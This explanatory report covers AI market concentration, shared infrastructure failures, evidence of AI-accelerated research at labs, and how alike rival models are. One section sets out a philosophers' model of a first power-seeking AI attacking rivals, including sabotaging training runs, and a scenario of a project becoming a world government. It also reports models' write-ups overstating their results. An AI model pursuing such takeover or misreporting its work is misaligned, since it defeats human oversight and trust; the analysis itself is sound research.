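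Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of its databases. Amazon ran three independent copies of the program that updates those addresses, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that old set, leaving the database in Amazon's Virginia region with no address. Running three copies did not protect against a flaw in how they worked together.

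Amazon's engineers restored the address in under three hours. But other services depended on the database, including the one that starts new servers, and full recovery took about 15 hours. People had trouble using Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, the game Roblox and several British banks, among other services. Many of these companies compete with one another or are in unrelated businesses, so their users had no reason to expect them to fail on the same morning.

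### A weakness in a shared standard

Some shared faults lie in a method that many programs use. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and nearly all websites rely on the same few algorithms for this. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure.

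Because the mathematics itself is at fault, these weaknesses were there from the start. Even if rival companies write separate programs that follow the same standard, every program will have them, however careful the programmers were. The companies can't correct the mathematics, so they have to move to a different method.

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers had designed to resist future quantum computers. These use different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight companies that support a faster move, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

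The second standard limits the damage only for those who have switched to it, and it can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. It could also become the next monoculture once everyone has switched. NIST seems to have anticipated this. In 2025 it chose another algorithm, HQC, as a backup for its main post-quantum key-agreement method because HQC relies on yet another kind of mathematics.

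### The case for a common platform

The main counterargument is that a common platform is quicker to repair. When Google fixes a flaw in Blink, the makers of Edge and Opera can use the fix, whereas three separate engines would need three teams to look for flaws. During the October 2025 outage, Amazon's customers mostly had to wait, but they didn't have to find or repair the fault themselves.

Phones offer some evidence for this. Apple sends updates directly to every iPhone, while most Android manufacturers first adapt Google's updates to their own devices. Galov reports that in September 2026, 57 per cent of iOS devices ran one recent release, iOS 26.6. Only 38 per cent of Android devices ran the most common version, Android 16, although Google had released Android 17 three months earlier. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in security, since Android phones can receive security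 fixes without upgrading to a new version.

A single supplier can write a fix quickly, but customers still have to install it. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable Microsoft database servers on the internet within about ten minutes, even though Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. In September 2026, 28 per cent of Windows desktops were still running Windows 10, almost a year after Microsoft ended standard support for it.

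Automatic updates largely solve that problem, but they can spread mistakes just as fast. CrowdStrike sent its file to everyone at once because new attacks spread quickly and customers wanted immediate protection. It has since introduced staged releases, in which a small group of computers gets each file first. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

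Staged releases delay protection for users who get the update later, and they only catch faults that show up quickly, such as a crash that is obvious within minutes. The cryptographic weaknesses went unnoticed through years of use on billions of devices, so a trial on 1 per cent of those devices would have missed them.

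## Concentration in the market for AI models

AI models have no standard source for market shares, unlike web browsers and cloud computing, where nearly everyone quotes figures from one or two research firms. Estimates from 2026 put the leading developer's share anywhere from 30 to more than 80 per cent, with OpenAI leading in some and Anthropic in others.

### What each measure leaves out

Thomas considers four ways to measure a developer's share. Each misses part of the market.

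| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover (revenue) | What customers pay | Free use, and AI that companies include in other products |
| Token volume | How much text the models process | What the work is worth, and models that people run on their own machines |
| Downloads | Interest in open-weight models | Closed models, and whether anyone uses a model after downloading it |
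| Web traffic | Visits to chatbots, including free ones | Phone apps, and software that calls a model directly |

Token counts are especially easy to misread, because some jobs use far more tokens than others, so a developer can gain token share without gaining customers. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use many tokens because they keep rereading their files and notes. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that agents now account for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, each request used about twelve times as many tokens as with the earlier K2.5.

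Competition authorities usually decide which products belong to a market, calculate each company's share, and then judge whether the largest company has the power to raise prices. Even the first step is hard for AI models, because a model that a bank downloads may or may not compete with one that it pays to use over the internet. Thomas argues that when nobody can calculate complete shares, the steps merge into a single analysis of how competition works. For instance, an authority might ask customers what they would do if their supplier raised its price.

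Even accurate market shares would be weak evidence of lasting power. *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (Hovenkamp, 2026) points out that shares can change abruptly when products are free, switching is easy and people use several at once, and cites the rapid growth of Grok and DeepSeek. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that would track entry, innovation, switching, changes in the ranking and access to essential inputs alongside shares. The dashboard would avoid relying on one misleading number, but someone would still have to decide how to weight each indicator.

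### Consumers

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from 65.3 per cent in December 2024 to 52.8 per cent in December 2025 (Digital Applied, 2026). By the end of May 2026 it had fallen to 46.4 per cent, its first reading below half, while Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 per cent (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026).

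ChatGPT was still growing, but its rivals were growing faster. Its app passed a billion monthly users that same month, and Sensor Tower (2026) calls it the fastest app ever to do so. Across apps and the web, ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

Dividing each of those figures by the matching share gives the same total, about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to have added up the users of every assistant. A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would then count twice. Someone who asked one question in May also counts as much as someone who used ChatGPT all day. The user numbers are uncertain too. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's own count for Gemini was already 750 million in February 2026.

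ChatGPT's lead is much larger in sessions than in users. Graphite, a research firm, estimates that in September 2026 ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of all sessions on the websites and apps of six chatbots, and that no rival had 10 per cent (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions, or about 56 for each of the users Sensor Tower counted in May. Gemini had fewer than 7.6 billion, or under 12 per user. The per-user figures are rough because they combine two firms' data from different months, but they suggest that many of Gemini's users seldom open it. Some probably use it inside Gmail and other Google products, and a count of website and app sessions would miss that use.

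### Businesses

Ramp, a company that manages corporate cards and expenses, counts how many of its American customers pay each AI developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. A business that pays two developers is counted under both, so these figures are not market shares, though some reports call them that. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

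Ramp's count also gives small and large businesses equal weight. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and that most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If a few of them changed supplier, revenue could shift sharply while the adoption figures barely moved. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026), the sample contains more than 85,000 businesses. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson 2026) warns that the sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems.

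Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates what businesses spend on APIs, the connections through which their software uses a developer's models. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 per cent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed companies' chief information officers, apparently around the end of 2025, and found that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of their spending on models. That is about twice Menlo's 2025 figure for OpenAI, and the few months between the estimates can't explain the gap. The two firms probably asked different kinds of company and counted different kinds of spending.

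Developers' revenues would help show how concentrated the market is, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business revenue by spring 2026. The 89% in an undated headline from The Information, *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, is the two companies' share of start-up revenue only. It excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, so it doesn't show that the two have a duopoly.

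### Gateways and open-weight models

Like OpenRouter, the web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway, which passes software companies' requests on to whichever model they choose. In July 2026, Anthropic processed 29.8 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and received 65.1 per cent of the money, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). DeepSeek processed a quarter of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8 per cent and Google 10.7 per cent. Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times that of everyone else. (Vercel works out spending from list prices, so any private discounts would change these shares.)

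According to Vercel, buyers first decide how good a model the task needs, then look for a low price among models of that quality. DeepSeek, which handled nearly a third of the coding tokens, and Anthropic, which received more than four-fifths of the coding money, seem to occupy separate niches, though the boundary is already moving. Until June, open-weight models received less than 4 per cent of spending on the gateway. In July, two newer and more expensive Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, pushed that share to 8.6 per cent. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that it had reached 14 per cent by August.

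Open-weight models' share of tokens depends heavily on where one looks:

- **Vercel.** It rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 36 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August.
- **OpenRouter.** The venture capitalist Tunguz found 69.1 per cent in June 2026, among tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed. Demirer and colleagues had found about 25 per cent there six months earlier.
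- **Businesses generally.** Menlo Ventures estimates 19 per cent of use in 2026, and 4 per cent of spending.

Gateway customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so they probably react to new models and lower prices sooner than other businesses do. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cautions against treating one gateway's figures as shares of the whole market.

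Pictures and video have different leaders. In July 2026 Google's models made 45 per cent of the images on Vercel's gateway and OpenAI's made 42 per cent. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, led in video.

Downloads are the least concentrated measure, and Chinese developers do best on it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Longpre and colleagues found the same shift in 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, and think DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be the start of a new concentration. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) nevertheless calls all existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

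### How far the measures disagree

None of these sources gives every developer's share, so the HHI can only be calculated as a range. In Sensor Tower's data, the top three assistants contribute 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026 points. The remaining 15.6 per cent adds almost nothing if many tiny assistants share it, and at most 134 points, because none of them can be larger than Claude, the third-largest assistant. The HHI is therefore between 3,026 and 3,160. The other rows use the same method.

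| Measure | Source and date | Largest shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sessions | Graphite, September 2026 | OpenAI 81% | 6,600–6,900 | 1.5 |
| Gateway spending | Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 65% | 4,430–4,930 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Business API spending | Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,070–4,090 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Assistant users | Sensor Tower, May 2026 | OpenAI 46%, Google 28%, Anthropic 10% | 3,030–3,160 | 3.2–3.3 |
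| Gateway tokens | Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 30%, DeepSeek 25%, OpenAI 13%, Google 11% | 1,790–2,020 | 5.0–5.6 |
| Open-weight downloads, by account | Longpre and colleagues, year to August 2025 | lmstudio-community 16% | at most 1,620 | at least 6.2 |

Although the two Vercel rows cover the same customers in the same month, the effective number is more than twice as high for tokens as for spending. The gateway is far above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market when measured by spending, but close to it when measured by tokens. The download figure counts repackaged models under repackagers such as lmstudio-community, not the models' original developers.

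Consumer use of AI assistants has become less concentrated, while business API spending appears to have become more so. ChatGPT's share of users in December 2024 was enough to put the effective number of assistants below 2.4, and that number has since risen. In business API spending, Menlo's figures imply that the effective number of developers fell from about 3.5 in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026.

### How long a lead lasts

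Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of developers rose from 9 to 47, and its count of active language models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks which models are on the "AI Economic Frontier", meaning they offer the best performance available at their price. Several developers can be on this frontier at once, some with a powerful, expensive model and others with a weaker, cheaper one. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight over three years, but each place on it lasted only a few months.

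The best models are also close in quality. In the Arena ranking, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The top four developers were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic was first, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI. A 22-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time.

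Tunguz (2026) calculates that the best model keeps its position for 41 days on average. Customers also switch to new models quickly, at least on gateways. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley 2026) reports that most traffic on Vercel's gateway now goes to models less than two months old. More developers may also be starting to compete. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model to compete with the leading models (Patience 2026, *Patience on AI*).

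The ranking of developers can remain stable even when models turn over rapidly. On Vercel's gateway, 81 per cent of the tokens in July 2026 went to models that had not been available on it six months earlier, yet Anthropic had received more than 60 per cent of the spending in every month on record. The lead in token volume changed more often. Between April and July, Google's share fell from nearly 40 per cent to 10.7 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter.

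Market shares can stay stable even as the customers change. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model for three weeks, until 1 July. Daily use on the gateway then returned almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model that month were new to it.

### The United States and China

The OECD found that the United States and China produce the overwhelming majority of leading models. American developers get far more web traffic than Chinese ones. Wang and Siler-Evans studied visits to the main American and Chinese chatbots from 135 countries, starting in April 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese chatbots' share of visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. Their share passed 10 per cent in 30 countries and 20 per cent in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and those with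 close ties to China.

The growth in Chinese chatbots after DeepSeek's release took few visits from American ones. Of every 100 chatbot visits before the release, 3 went to Chinese chatbots and 97 to American ones. Visits to Chinese chatbots then rose by 460 per cent, to about 17. If those were 13 per cent of the new total, the total was about 129, and visits to American chatbots had also risen, to about 112. Other Chinese chatbots kept growing too. DeepSeek seems mostly to have attracted new use, and part of its gain in share didn't last. By August 2025, when monthly visits to all chatbots had reached nearly 8.2 billion, American chatbots had about 93 per cent of them.

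Web traffic probably understates China's position, because it misses any use of Chinese open-weight models outside the developers' own chatbots. Four Chinese developers made all the open-weight models used on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, which accounted for 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending. Neither figure is a good measure of use inside China, where most people can't easily get American chatbots.

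### An oligopoly with a long tail

All the measures of money and consumer use show an oligopoly, a market in which a few companies make most of the sales, and the OECD also calls it one. Most of the 47 developers the OECD counted have very little of the market. Four of them received 89 per cent of the spending on Vercel's gateway, and Menlo estimates that all the developers outside the top three shared 5 per cent. The ranking among the leaders is much less settled.

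These figures are poor guides to the next five years, partly because they cover so little time. Vercel's records cover less than a year. ChatGPT's share of users fell by 19 percentage points in 17 months. At that rate it would reach zero by the end of 2029, which is very unlikely.

Market shares also depend on investors' willingness to keep covering losses. OpenAI's losses were very large even in the quarter when it took in $10 billion.

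And because these shares count companies, they can't show how alike the companies' models are.

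## Whether AI-led research could make one developer's lead permanent

Today's market shares may be a poor guide to the long run if AI takes over AI research. Korinek and Vipra suggested that a leader could use its own AI to speed up its work. Suppose one developer's model becomes good enough to do most of the work of building the next one. Each new model then does that work faster than the last, and a rival that started three months behind may never catch up. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating. The winner might not be today's market leader, because a developer with few customers could still have the best model for doing research.

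### What a three-month lag is worth

The research organisation METR measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours. If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of:

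2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of three months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 0.9 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

In every row, the follower reaches each level exactly three months after the leader. The gap in ability widens only because the leader makes more progress in those three months.

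The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more dramatic case, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. In it, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover" point, where the system begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead, it has a superintelligent system in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

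A fixed lag doesn't make a lead permanent, though. If progress levels off, the follower reaches the same level a few months later. The leader stays ahead only if it uses those months to get something the follower can't get later, such as most of the world's AI chips, or to stop the follower altogether.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks in the second half of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

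The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

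*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, which suggests that its lead depends partly on keeping what it has learned from rivals.

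METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

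Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was automating parts of the process (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

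In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. This may not contradict the October report, because AI can do much of the work without speeding up overall progress, especially if people spend the time they save on checking its output. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the lab's formal assessment.

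In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models can do one of the more creative parts of AI research (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew about the human method.

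Other tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate that work.

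These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. Developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training a model to choose a good research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. AI could therefore double the pace of research while people still make the most important decisions. The loop might speed up sharply if AI learned to make those decisions too, and METR reports that Anthropic's researchers see early signs of this.

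### Why twice the progress takes ten times the labour

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't produce equally fast progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help Anthropic's researchers to double overall progress:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must improve about two to three times as fast.
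2. Improving efficiency takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes about four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

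Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. By simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

But the square root in her second step also limits how much extra labour speeds up research. If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery again takes another fourfold increase in labour, even before the remaining discoveries get harder.

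Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first stage and weaker evidence for the other two. The findings count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more computing power, because Anthropic has already doubled its pace mainly by adding labour. But a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs than anyone can yet afford.

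Davidson therefore considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable. Even without one, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how strong that finding is.

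### Whether rivals can keep up

A shortage of computing power may help some developers catch up with the leader. If AI makes research labour plentiful, chips become the scarcer input, and the developer with the most chips gains. In Cotra's simple model, a follower with four times as much computing power for experiments could match a leader with four times as much research labour. Google is an obvious candidate to catch up this way, because it had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025.

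Google has caught up from well behind. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on its intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous large model had scored 30. On Epoch AI's index in October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

METR's estimates imply that by then Anthropic had been improving its models at about twice the earlier pace for a year. If its rivals had not also sped up, we would expect it to be well ahead. Anthropic did take first place on Artificial Analysis' index in November, with Claude Fable 5.2, but the top-ranked developer has often changed.

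A developer's lead may be larger than public rankings show, because developers can use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

Keeping a model internal also stops rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research. But a developer that holds back its best model gives up revenue it may need to buy chips. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because staff change jobs and someone may steal the model's parameters.

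A small developer with little computing power might know exactly how the leader trained its model and still be unable to afford the experiments. Faster research could therefore leave three or four rich developers close together and everyone else further behind.

### When the first system could stop the second

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who are philosophers, ask when the first very powerful AI system could prevent any other from becoming a threat. They consider only artificial general intelligence (AGI) that plans strategically, seeks power and acts on its own goals. In their model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. Four lengths of time matter:

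- **Takeoff time** is how long a new system takes to become able to plan an attack or a defence. It is the same for both systems.
- **Lag** is how long after the first system's takeoff the second one's begins.
- **Attack time** is how long the first system then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- **Defence time** is how long the second system needs to protect itself.

The first system can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. A single winner emerges if:

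attack time < lag + defence time

In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 days, the attack takes 30 on average and the defence takes 3 (the choice of days is only for illustration). The second system is therefore ready on average 12 days before the attack. The standard deviations of the three times are 3, 3 and 1 days, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The attack comes first only if the gap is about 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 0.003. If the lag is instead 60 days and the attack takes 6, with the defence still taking 3, a single winner is almost certain.

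With a lag of three months, the model therefore predicts a single winner unless an attack takes longer than that. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be faster than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. If each side has time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the flaw the attacker found will still be open. With enough investment, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws.

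Defences can be slow even when the remedy already exists, as with the post-quantum standards, which OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to finish adopting.

### Would the first system attack?

The simplest version of the model assumes that the first system always attacks, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let the system choose by comparing expected benefits. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success is enough.

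They conclude that the first system will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, but they define the systems as power-seeking. An AI that reliably did what its developer wanted would attack only if the developer told it to, and the developer's managers would have to worry about prison. OpenAI and Anthropic could have kept quiet about the cryptographic weaknesses they found, but they announced them together. This is a single case and involves companies rather than independent AI systems, but it shows that those able to attack don't always do so.

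Several other assumptions also favour a single winner:

- The first system knows that it is first. If it is unsure, it has more reason to spend its time on defence, because an unknown rival may already be preparing to attack.
- It has only one rival. If each attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of defeating three rivals is 73 per cent, and the chance of defeating ten is 35 per cent. If all the rivals have the same flaw, however, one method of attack might defeat them all.
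- The systems don't bargain. Both could gain from trade instead of fighting, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the weaker one could trust the stronger one to keep an agreement.
- Timing alone decides the outcome. In a more realistic version, a more capable attacker would have a better chance, and the growing gap in Bostrom's example would matter again.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer an outcome with several powers, partly because they expect at least some of the systems to be aligned with human interests. Whether that is likely depends on how independent the systems' faults are.

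### From leading project to world government

A single power could also emerge if the AI system does exactly what its owner wants. The philosopher William MacAskill explains how in a work-in-progress note for Forethought, *AGI and World Government* (2026). Someone has to decide whose instructions the first AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the board of the project that built it. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might control a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. The project would become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

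According to the note, this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, how little the project depends on outsiders, and who owns it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts out far more powerful and can watch the company or take it over. A government's project has no authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared the model. An alliance of governments would be harder to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. These checks work only if governments notice in time, and much of the evidence about research speed is secret.

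MacAskill also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and the effects on the rest of the world come slowly enough for existing governments to cope. The main argument for this is that physical and institutional change is slow. Even an excellent chip design is of little use until someone builds a factory that can make it, and organisations take time to change their procedures however good the model is.

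In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, slow change makes an attack take longer. Suppose a leader needs two years to build enough factories and weapons to overrule other powers. A rival that is three months behind and needs six months to protect itself would be ready after nine months, and power would stay divided. The rival may not have that long if the leader can attack without building anything. The leader might sabotage its rivals' training runs or persuade officials to shut them down, and it could do either with the computers it already has.

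## How alike models from different developers are

Researchers have compared rival developers' models by their mistakes, by their answers to open questions and by their internal workings.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to each question. They measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

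| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of the combinations themselves and found that different companies' models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

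Kim and colleagues then estimated which features are associated with higher agreement. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rose to about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.

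Better models therefore made fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes were more alike. Today's models are much more accurate than the ones in this study, so they may share even more of their errors, though these data can't show whether the pattern has continued.

The measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Two people who don't know the capital of Australia are both more likely to guess Sydney than Hobart, even if they have never met. Some of the agreement between models must come from tempting wrong answers like this.

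### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. A score close to 1 means that the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

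The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from rival developers in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

The only reference point Jiang and colleagues gave for these scores was that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is far too easy to exceed. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time. Pairs like this, which answer the same request with different ideas, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

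Part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, but both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different developers' models give similar answers.

Jiang and colleagues also compared models directly. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that these came from about 8 models on average. If each model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The models therefore overlap considerably but are far from interchangeable.

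Neither study shows whether people's answers are more varied than the models'. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may simply reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

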